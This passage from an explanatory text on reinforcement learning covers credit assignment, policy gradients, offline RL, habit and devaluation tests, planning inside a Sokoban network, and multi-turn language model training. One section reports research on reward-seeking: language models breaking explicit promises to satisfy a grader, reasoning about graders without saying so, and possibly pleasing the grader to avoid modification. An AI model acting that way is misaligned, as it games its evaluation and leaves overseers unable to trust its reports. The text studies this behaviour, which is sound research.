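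Let the probability of investing on the first step be $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ starts at 0. The gradient is then 0.5 for investing and −0.5 for taking. With $\alpha = 1$, REINFORCE makes one of three changes to $\theta$ for the first step.

| Episode | Probability | Return | Change to θ | Change after subtracting 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, take in H | 0.5 | 3 | +1.5 | +0.375 |
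| Take, take | 0.25 | 2 | −1 | +0.125 |
| Take, invest | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.625 |
| Average | | 2.25 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

The average change would raise the probability of investing from 50% to about 59%. If we used the immediate reward instead of the return, the average change would be −0.25 and the probability would fall to about 44%.

A single episode can still push the policy the wrong way. Every return here is positive, so whichever action the agent takes becomes more likely, even if it is the worse one. The usual remedy, shown in the last column, is to subtract the average return, so that an action becomes more likely only when it does better than average. The average change stays the same, because the gradients for the two actions cancel out when both are multiplied by the same number. The individual changes vary much less, from +0.125 to +0.625 instead of from −1 to +1.5, and in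 this example they are all in the right direction.

### Why the learner needs no model

It may seem that this calculation leaves something out. Changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, so we might expect to need the derivative of the environment's behaviour as well. To see why we don't, write the probability of a whole run $\tau$ of states and actions:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

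Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and for the environment's transitions don't contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The expected return is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability $P$ times its return. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, we can get the gradient of the expected return by multiplying each run's return by the sum above and averaging over the runs that occur. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so we can drop those rewards from the return that multiplies its term in the sum. Without discounting, this gives the REINFORCE update.

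Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the general form, the **policy gradient theorem**:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The formula has no derivative of $d^{\pi}$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ accounts for the effect of actions on later states, since it is higher for actions that lead to better states. The learner needs only the derivatives of its own policy and the returns it receives to estimate the gradient, so it can learn to use its influence on a game, a factory or a person without a model of how they work.

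Estimating $Q^{\pi}$ from single returns is slow because returns vary widely. Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods that use value functions, and that learning a value function seemed essential for rapid learning. An **actor-critic** method therefore trains both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), and uses the critic to judge whether a result was better than usual. PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, works this way.

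In value-based methods, a tiny change in an estimated value can switch the agent from one action to another, and Sutton and colleagues cite simple problems where Q-learning with approximate values never settles on a policy. Policy gradients also avoid this weakness, because small changes in a policy's weights cause only small changes in its behaviour. Sutton and colleagues proved that one version of the method, with a critic of a suitable form, converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may be much better.

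### Planning with a learned model

An agent can also use its experience to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, then apply a method such as value iteration to those estimates. Episode 1 of the Q-learning example contains each possible action once. If the agent assumes that an action always has the same result, that one episode gives it a complete and correct model of the two-state problem. Value iteration then gives 27 for investing and 25.3 for taking, while Q-learning's estimate for investing is still 0. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) note in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* that an agent can also use a learned model to generate imagined runs.

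An inaccurate model can lead to a bad plan. Suppose the can-collecting robot has searched twice with a low battery and found two cans each time without running flat. If the true risk of running flat is three in ten per search, the battery survives two such searches 49% of the time. A model based only on these two searches would put the risk at zero, so the planner would keep searching and never recharge. The robot would correct the model after its battery first ran flat, which carries a penalty of 3.

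### An action never tried earns no credit

In the Q-learning example, the agent had to invest in episode 2 although its estimates favoured taking by 0.5 to 0. If it had always chosen the action with the highest estimate, it would have kept taking. The estimate for taking would have risen to 0.975 and then towards 10, while the estimate for investing stayed at 0. The agent would have behaved like a greedy agent, even though its algorithm counts later reward.

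Policy gradients have a similar problem. If the two-step policy invests first with probability $p$, the average change to $\theta$ is $1.5\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.375 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.0015 when $p$ is 0.001. If $p$ is zero, the agent never sees what investing leads to. A learned model has no data about an untried action either, so a planner's prediction of its result is a guess.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores each estimate separately. Rewards must also be bounded, and the learning rates must shrink, but not so fast that learning stops early. A constant rate of 0.5 works in the two-state problem only because nothing in it is random. Watkins and Dayan add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in such random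 environments under weaker conditions on which states and actions the agent tries.

A common way to meet the condition is to pick a random action on a small share of steps. This works well when a single unusual action is enough to reveal something better, as in L, but badly when only a long, exact sequence leads to reward. An agent that chooses at random between two actions gets ten choices in a row right once in 1,024 attempts on average.

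When an agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether the problem is exploration or credit assignment. A survey by Pignatelli and colleagues uses the example of an agent that has to pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Through exploration, the agent has to reach the reward for the first time by chance. Through credit assignment, it then has to learn from the record that picking up the key mattered. If the record contains enough successes and the agent still doesn't improve, the problem is credit assignment. How many successes are enough is an open question, and the survey suggests using that number to test credit assignment methods, since a better method should need fewer.

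### Delay, weak influence and many routes

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the difficulty of credit assignment to the structure of the task, including the delay between an action and its reward. During that delay, the agent may need to do more before the early action pays off, as when it carries the key to the door, or the result may already be fixed, so that its decisions no longer matter. In both cases, eligibility traces and discounting give the most credit to the most recent actions. An agent that picks up the key and wanders for hundreds of steps before reaching the reward will give its last few random moves more credit than picking up the key.

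Actions can also have little influence on the outcome, as in very random environments or tasks where nearly every sequence of actions ends in the same failure. If one action wins 51% of the time and another wins 50%, the agent would need about 20,000 trials of each before the difference was twice its standard error.

The third difficulty is that many routes can lead to the same outcome, and no single decision is essential to reaching it. An agent usually finds one of these routes without trouble, so its reward may be high. But it tends to stop exploring once it has found a few, and its value estimates for the rest stay poor. Its advantage estimates then become inaccurate too, because the advantage of an action depends on the values of the alternatives. If the environment changes and blocks the familiar route, the agent may do badly.

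### Errors that grow with distance

Long delays make learning difficult even when the agent has plenty of successful examples. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied **offline reinforcement learning**, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Their simulated tasks included rearranging cubes with a robot arm and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

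None of four standard methods, including plain imitation, solved all four of the hardest tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest cube task. Larger networks, with up to 591 million weights, helped on some tasks but not on that one. Poor recordings were probably not the cause, because the same methods solved versions with fewer objects using recordings made by the same procedure.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a simulated combination lock. The agent moves through a row of states, each with two possible actions. The correct action moves it forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end. The recordings covered all the states and actions, so exploration could not affect the results.

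One experiment compared one-step Q-learning with a version that used 64-step returns, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. Both versions had similar temporal-difference errors, so each estimate roughly agreed with its target. But the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. The one-step version's performance also fell faster as the lock got longer.

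Small errors add up because each estimate includes the error in the next one. Without discounting, if every estimate is 0.01 above its target, the estimate 500 steps from the end is 5 too high. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little with the lock. On the robot tasks, n-step returns often improved results a great deal, as did splitting the policy into one part that chooses subgoals and another that reaches them. No method mastered all four tasks.

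Longer returns eventually hurt learning because they include more of the mistakes in the recordings. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) measured this in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* with five versions of the giant maze, which takes thousands of steps to solve and signals success only at the goal.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One-step learning | 0% |
| n-step returns, n = 4 | 38.4% |
| n-step returns, n = 64 | 6.1% |
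| Long-horizon Q-learning, 64-step recordings | 75.7% |

The method keeps the one-step target and adds a check over longer stretches. Acting as well as possible can't be worse, on average, than repeating the recorded actions for a while and then acting as well as possible. After episode 1 in the two-state problem, for example, the estimate for investing is 0. But the recording shows that investing led to a reward of 3 and then to H, which has an estimate of 1.5. This implies a value of at least 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 3.915, so the check raises the estimate for investing.

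A similar check lowers the estimate for a later step if that estimate implies that the agent could have done better than its best action at an earlier step. The checks apply only when estimates break these rules, so they avoid a problem with n-step returns, where a recording of poor actions can lower a good estimate.

The downward check matters in the maze, where every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step learning, the average estimate rose above zero and grew to more than 900. With the checks, the estimates stayed in the possible range.

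The rule holds only on average, so in a random environment a lucky recording can push an estimate too high. Abraham and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the robots' actions, and their method matched or beat one-step learning at every noise level they tried.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the problem by training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in simple environments without randomness and with unlimited data. In the two-state problem, an agent that judged one-step segments only by their rewards would prefer taking, no matter how many segments it had.

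### Assigning credit without relying on time

Some methods credit an early action directly instead of passing the credit back through every step. RUDDER, a 2019 method that Pignatelli and colleagues describe, trains a network to predict an episode's return from what has happened so far. It then rewards each step by the change in that prediction. If picking up the key raises the predicted return from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent immediately gets a reward of 0.8, however far away the door is.

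Another approach, hindsight credit assignment, compares how often the policy takes an action with how often it took that action in episodes that ended with a given return $z$:

$$\text{credit} = \Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, z)}\Big)\, z$$

Suppose success brings a return of 1, and the agent picks up the key in half of all episodes but in every successful one. Picking up the key gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. If the agent also jumps on the spot in half of all episodes and in half of the successful ones, jumping gets a credit of 0. The formula doesn't use the number of steps between the action and the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues report that methods like RUDDER consistently do better than their temporal-difference baselines, but nobody has proved that they assign credit more accurately.

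These methods must learn from the agent's own experience which events matter. Corcoll and colleagues instead gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the record of each episode and asked it which earlier events explained the outcome. A program then moved the reward to those events. The agent was an ordinary neural network trained with PPO.

They tested this in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools, and gave the agent all its reward at the end of the episode. In one example, the final reward of 4 came from collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The language model's explanations first moved the reward to those three achievements. A second round moved some of it further back, to placing a table and making a pickaxe. The total was still 4, so an agent can't get more reward by repeating an intermediate step, as Randløv and Alstrøm's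 cyclist did.

In the main Crafter experiment, which used only the first round, PPO without this help stayed close to random play at every episode length from 150 to 1,000 steps. LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to interpret rewards, made some progress. Corcoll and colleagues' method did only slightly better than LaRe at 150 steps, but about twice as well at 1,000 steps.

A similar pattern appeared in WordCraft, a game of combining items to make new ones. When the goal took two combinations, every method solved it. When it took three, PPO did little better than chance and LaRe barely learned, while the new method performed nearly as well as a version that received the true recipes.

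The language model had a large advantage because it already had general knowledge of which materials and tools depend on which others, while PPO had to discover this by trial and error. The method would probably help less in an environment with unfamiliar rules, where a plausible but incorrect explanation could shift the reward to the wrong action.

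## Whether a trained agent looks ahead

Training can make an agent more likely to give up reward now because doing so led to more reward later, even if nothing in the agent represents those consequences. This is easy to confuse with the agent predicting what the action will lead to and choosing it for that reason.

Two agents can learn to invest in the two-state problem in different ways. One uses Q-learning. In state L, it has stored estimates of 27 for investing and 25.3 for taking, and it picks the action with the higher estimate. Neither estimate includes the fact that investing leads to H, or that H gives a reward of 3. The other agent has a model containing those facts, and calculates 27 and 25.3 from them each time it chooses. Both agents invest every time, so no record of their behaviour during training would let us tell them apart.

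By Butlin's definition, investing is instrumental behaviour in both agents, because each invests as a result of what investing contributes to its return. But only the agent with the model looks ahead. The difference matters once something changes, for example if H stops yielding reward.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists faced the same problem in animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, which psychologists call **goal-directed** behaviour. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the press, which makes the behaviour a **habit**. To find out which, psychologists use a test called **outcome devaluation**, in which they make the food worthless to the rat and see whether it stops pressing.

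The review *Investigating habits* describes an early version of this test by Adams. Animals learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever, for a reward. Adams then gave them the reward together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that they came to dislike it. When the animals returned to the task, it no longer produced the reward.

Experimenters give no food during the test because an animal that got the food again could learn from the unpleasant result to stop pressing. If an animal presses less from the start without any food, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Pressing also declines because no food arrives, so experimenters compare these animals with others that went through the same procedure with a different food, as *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* explains.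 Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting animals eat their fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had 45 minutes of access before the test to either the flavour it had worked for or another one.

To run the same test on the two agents, we change the reward in H from 3 to 0, keep each agent in H until it has learned this, then return it to L. The agent with a model calculates that investing is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 and taking is worth 10, so it takes at once. The Q-learning agent has lowered its estimate for H to 0, but its estimates in L are still 27 for investing and 25.3 for taking, so it invests. It switches to taking only after that investment has lowered its estimate for investing, to 13.5 with a learning rate of 0.5.

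Researchers often match goal-directed behaviour with model-based learning, and habits with **model-free** learning, which stores action values or a policy but no model of what leads to what. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) use this match to build both kinds of learning into one program in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*. Some evidence from people supports the match, since Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) linked model-based learning to sensitivity to devaluation in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*.

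*Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan, 2001) describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine and colleagues which shows that the same animal can pass the test for one action and fail it for another. The researchers taught hungry rats an action that produced a food pellet. They then added an earlier step, so that a rat had to perform action 1 and then action 2 to get the pellet. Finally, they tested the rats with neither action producing food. Half the rats were hungry and half had eaten their fill of ordinary food.

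The full rats started the sequence with action 1 just as often as the hungry rats, but they finished it with action 2 much less often.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave rats some of the pellets before the test, with no chance to perform either action. Some rats ate them while hungry and others while full, but all were full during the test. Those that had eaten the pellets while hungry behaved like the full rats in the first experiment. Those that had eaten them while full gave up action 1 as well. It seems that the rats had to learn what a pellet was worth to them when full, and that this new value then affected an action two steps away from the food without further practice.

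Dayan points out that standard value learning doesn't predict this. A program could treat hunger as part of the state, but it would have to go through the sequence again while full before its choices changed. The rats must have had some information about where action 1 led. This could be a full model or what Dayan calls a successor representation, which stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in each later state.

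For example, an agent in the two-state problem could store that investing leads to 9 discounted steps in H (0.9 + 0.81 + …) and multiply this by the current reward there. The result is 27 when the reward is 3, and 0 when the reward is 0. This agent would pass the devaluation test without working through the future step by step. It would fail a test in which investing no longer led to H, because the stored 9 would be out of date.

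Failing the devaluation test is also hard to interpret. Studies usually find that animals and people respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training, as if practice had turned the action into a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats pressed a lever less for devalued food after 16 training sessions and kept pressing after 31, as expected, but they also kept pressing after only 2 or 8. Unlike the rats with 31 sessions, the rats with 2 or 8 did not clearly prefer the lever they had trained on to an unfamiliar one, so their persistence was probably not an ordinary habit.

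### Plans inside a Sokoban player

If the agent is a neural network, we can also look inside it. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm. The trained network could still contain something like a model, because in some tasks predicting the results of moves is a good way to earn reward. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a model in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

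The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gets 10 when all four are in place. It also loses 0.01 for each step.

The network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. It runs through its layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method and a discount factor of 0.97 for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. It has no built-in component for predicting the next board or searching through moves.

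They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. Their guess was that a plan in this network would consist of two pieces of information about each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever

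To check this, they trained **linear probes**, which are very simple classifiers. Each probe took only the 32 numbers for one square and output "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". The correct labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. They scored the probes with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Averaged over the five labels, probes on the last layer scored about 0.85 for the player's steps and 0.87 for pushes. Probes given what was on the square instead of the network's memory scored 0.23 and 0.25.

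That comparison is a little unfair, since a single square of the board contains very little information. With the eight neighbouring squares included, probes scored 0.52 for pushes using the board and 0.94 using the network's memory. Probes for the agent's exact move one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline. The plan therefore seems to be a map of arrows on the board, not an ordered list of moves.

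Bush and colleagues read the arrows after each pass through the network and saw plans form. Chains of arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the first plan was to move a box down a short corridor to a target, but doing so would have cut the player off from another box. A few passes later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

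To test whether the arrows affected behaviour or were only a by-product, the researchers changed them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent uses the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's memory of the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long route after this change and after adding random patterns of similar size.

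| Layer changed | Player's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In another set of levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and there is another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a reward of 1 immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way first. Playing normally, the agent solved none of 200 such levels. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave its network three extra passes for each step it waited, it solved the vast majority.

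The agent needed more time for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels in a related set, it needed no extra steps when the corridor had length 2, two for length 10, and three for length 14. During the wait, the arrows extended from the far end of the corridor towards the entrance, and the plan for the near box changed once they got there. The researchers could also get the agent to solve trap levels without waiting by adding the missing arrows to its memory. So this agent does look ahead, but it acts like a greedy one when it has to move before its search has got far enough.

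*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network, also trained with a model-free method, plans ahead. Certain channels of its memory store future pushes, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a planned path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

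It is less clear how far this extends to other networks. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a Sokoban network that makes only one pass per move, and preliminary signs in one with no memory. In a small version of Pac-Man, they found little trace of the plan they first looked for, but some evidence, weaker than in Sokoban, of a plan covering the next 16 steps. Sokoban suits these studies because a network can store the plan for each square at the matching place in its memory. They write that it is still unknown whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

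Pausing to think can be an instrumental action, because it may lead to a better move. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) studies when model-free training leads an agent to take such "thought actions" and describes a task without language in which thinking would emerge because it raises reward.

### Does the agent look ahead to reward?

The Sokoban agent's plans connect boxes to targets. The network forms these plans even on boards where the player is missing and no move can earn reward. This suggests that the agent plans to put boxes on targets, but it is not evidence that the network represents reward as a goal. In Sokoban, putting boxes on targets always brings reward. A more capable agent could get reward without doing so, for example by tampering with the program that calculates its score.

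Alex Turner, who also led the work on power-seeking, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that seek reward. By a "reward optimizer", Turner means an agent that reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. The argument has five steps:

1. Reward changes the network. Policy gradient methods use reward to adjust the weights, and this works even if the network doesn't represent reward at all.
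2. The adjustment builds on the computations already at work. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so this is what training strengthens. If the room happens to be blue, we don't expect the robot to start seeking blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to seek reward.
3. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it, such as a clean floor. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who mostly care about other things.
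4. No theorem forces the agent towards reward. Proofs that a learner converges to the best policy, such as Watkins and Dayan's for Q-learning, assume that it keeps trying every action. A real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. In the same way, a drug can't make an addict of somebody who never tries it.
5. A capable agent could keep things this way. Suppose the robot can predict that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button instead of collecting rubbish. If it aims to collect rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

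In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. The essay also allows that agents may care about reward to some extent, and that training on many different tasks could strengthen reasoning about reward, which would be useful in all of them. It does not settle what happens when training starts from a language model already trained on text.

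Paul Christiano, who helped to popularise learning rewards from people's choices, replied in a comment on the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions that it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select the reward-seeking policy. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which he called "an extremely strong condition". He also found the comparison with people weak, because human brains do a lot besides search for policies that earn reward.

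Suppose a scoring program rewards a wrong answer instead of the right one in one task out of twenty. An agent that always gives the right answer receives an average reward of 0.95 per task, while one that always works out which answer the program will reward, and gives it, receives 1. If a policy uses the second approach with probability $p$, the average REINFORCE update is $0.05\,p(1-p)$, which is almost zero when $p$ is tiny, as it was for investing. Christiano's argument is therefore strong if the agent already reasons about its score fairly often, but weak if it almost never does.

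Jacob Cannell objected separately to the fifth step in the same discussion. Turner had described an agent that learned in training to seek raspberries and avoids a more rewarding blueberry because eating it would change its aims. Cannell replied that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward itself, and would go for the blueberry. Whether the agent would go for the blueberry depends on whether its choices follow predicted reward or predicted raspberries, which is the original question.

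We could determine whether a particular agent looks ahead by using a devaluation test. We would change the agent's beliefs about reward, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour follows the reward or the task.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a test of this kind on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. An automated **grader** scored the model's outputs during that run.

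The researchers made two copies of each saved version and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both sets described what each party prefers and never how AI models behave, so a model couldn't simply imitate what it was trained on. The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise a test. In the test, each copy had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

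| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that reads only that the grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. They saw this happen in early experiments. They also tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

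To test whether the late model had simply become more responsive to anything it read, the team used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's influence rose during training, though more strongly on some tasks than others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and the leadership, against each other.

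This is good evidence for the pattern Christiano predicted, at least in these models. It doesn't refute Turner's account of agents that start from nothing. Language models may have read a great deal about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so $p$ in the calculation above is probably not tiny for them. The 87% is also close to the rate before the model read any documents, so the main effect was that the late model mostly stopped breaking its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

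There is also evidence from inside such networks. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report on its model Claude Fable 5, which found that the model reasoned about graders without putting it into words more often as training went on. When researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Like the changes to the arrows in Sokoban, this intervention shows that the representation affected what the model did.

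A model that follows its grader may treat the grader's approval as an end, or as a means of keeping its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish the two, because both models would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed. The two models would probably behave differently once the grader's approval could no longer affect anything else they were pursuing.

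## Language models trained on one reply or on a whole task

Whether a language model can learn to choose words for the sake of later reward depends on what is defined as one action in training. The model writes in **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. An action can be a single token or a whole reply, and reward can come after each reply or only at the end of a long task.

When a language model outputs a token, the program that runs it adds the token to the text, and the longer text is the model's next input. Nothing else happens in between, so the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. After a whole reply, the next input also includes a user's answer or the result of a command run by a computer. The model can influence that response but can't fix it in advance.

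Language models are usually trained on one reply at a time. The model writes the next reply in a conversation from a dataset, and a reward model or an automatic check gives the reply a score that all its tokens share. The model can therefore learn instrumental actions within a reply, such as writing out its working before an answer because this makes a correct answer more likely. But the episode ends with the reply's last token, and the user's next message never affects the reward. So at the level of replies, the conversation is a bandit problem, even if the dataset supplies earlier messages as context.

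The two training objectives look like this:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In single-turn training, the conversation so far, $s$, comes from a fixed dataset $D$, whatever the model does. In multi-turn training, only the opening message is independent of the model's behaviour. Each later state $s_{t+1}$ consists of $s_t$, the model's reply $a_t$ and the response to that reply, $x_{t+1}$, so changing the policy changes the conversations the model has to respond to.

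### What a clarifying question is worth

Suppose a user asks for a program that counts the words in a file, without saying whether "don't" is one word or two. Both readings are equally likely. The model can guess or ask. The right program earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

Single-turn training favours guessing, which is worth 0.5, over asking, which is worth 0. If the conversation continues for one more turn, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a model that asks gets an answer and then writes the right program, for a return of 0.9. A model that guesses is right half the time. When it is wrong, the user complains, and the model gets it right on the second try with probability $q$, so guessing is worth $0.5 + 0.45q$.

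With $q = 1$, guessing is worth 0.95 and is still the better choice. Asking is better only if $q$ is below about 0.89. So the multi-turn objective favours questions only when a wrong start is hard to undo.

Language models seem to have trouble recovering from wrong starts. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models on maths problems in which a simulated user revealed the conditions bit by bit. The later a model first attempted an answer, the better it did in the end. But standard single-turn training, with a reward for correct answers, made the models attempt answers to incomplete problems more often.

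Their remedy still uses single-turn training. A second model makes some of the training problems unsolvable by removing one or two conditions. On these problems, a reply gets a reward of 1 if it asks a question, hedges, discusses the problem or declines to answer, and 0 if it attempts an answer. On the bit-by-bit conversations, a model with 7 billion weights scored 35.4% before training, 47.2% after standard training and 55.4% after the modified training. Standard training still helped overall, which the researchers attribute to better maths.

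This works because the designers decided in advance when asking is useful. A good question, a vague one and a refusal all earn a reward of 1, and the difference between them shows only in the user's next message.

### Comparing whole conversations

Human raters have the same problem as an automatic reward. If they compare a direct answer with a clarifying question, they can't easily tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and how the model uses that response. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and proposes comparing finished conversations instead of single replies.

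In the test, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student. The student learned best in a particular way, such as through class discussion or hands-on activities, but the teacher was not told which. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, took the place of human raters. The single-turn baseline learned from comparisons of two replies at the same point in a conversation, in which Gemini Ultra estimated how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation.

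With 3 billion weights, the teacher trained using a reward model learned from whole conversations beat this baseline in 82% of comparisons. The teacher trained with the team's own algorithm, which uses the training preferences directly without a reward model, beat it in more than 90%. With 770 million weights, the figures were only 55% and 72%. Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the comparisons, so these figures show how well each teacher learned to match Gemini Ultra's preferences, but not whether students would have learned more.

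A second baseline played both replies out to the end of the conversation before comparing them. A smaller judge rated it about equal to the first baseline, and whole-conversation training with a reward model won about 60% of comparisons against each. Shani and colleagues suspect that the played-out estimates became outdated, because they measured how good a reply was if the old teacher continued the conversation, and training kept changing the teacher.

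Comparing whole conversations costs much more than comparing replies, so such data are scarce. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the common preference datasets contain mostly single replies, or conversations that differ only in their last turn. They had a language model generate 31,000 pairs in which one conversation was worse throughout. A reward model trained with these extra pairs chose better replies over three turns, again as judged by a language model.

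### Scoring a reply by what it leads to

Another approach keeps the single reply as the thing to score, and puts the future into the score. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give each reply the expected score of the conversation it leads to:

$$\text{score}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)}\big[R^*(s_t, a_t, \text{rest})\big]$$

This is an action value estimated by simulation. After each candidate reply, a language model plays a user whose goal the assistant can't see, and the two continue the conversation for up to $w$ more turns. The conversation score $R^*$ is task success plus a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

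One of their examples resembles the word counter. A user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. Reply A immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, though the user requested neither. Reply B asks what the user wants. A model judging helpfulness rated A above B. A reward for passing tests gave both replies 0, since A's code was wrong and B contained no code. With $w = 2$ or $w = 3$, B scored much higher, because the user's answers led to code that passed every test.

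Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on three tasks with simulated users.

| Task and measure | Base model | Base model told to ask questions | Trained on simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code, tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Solving maths problems, correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

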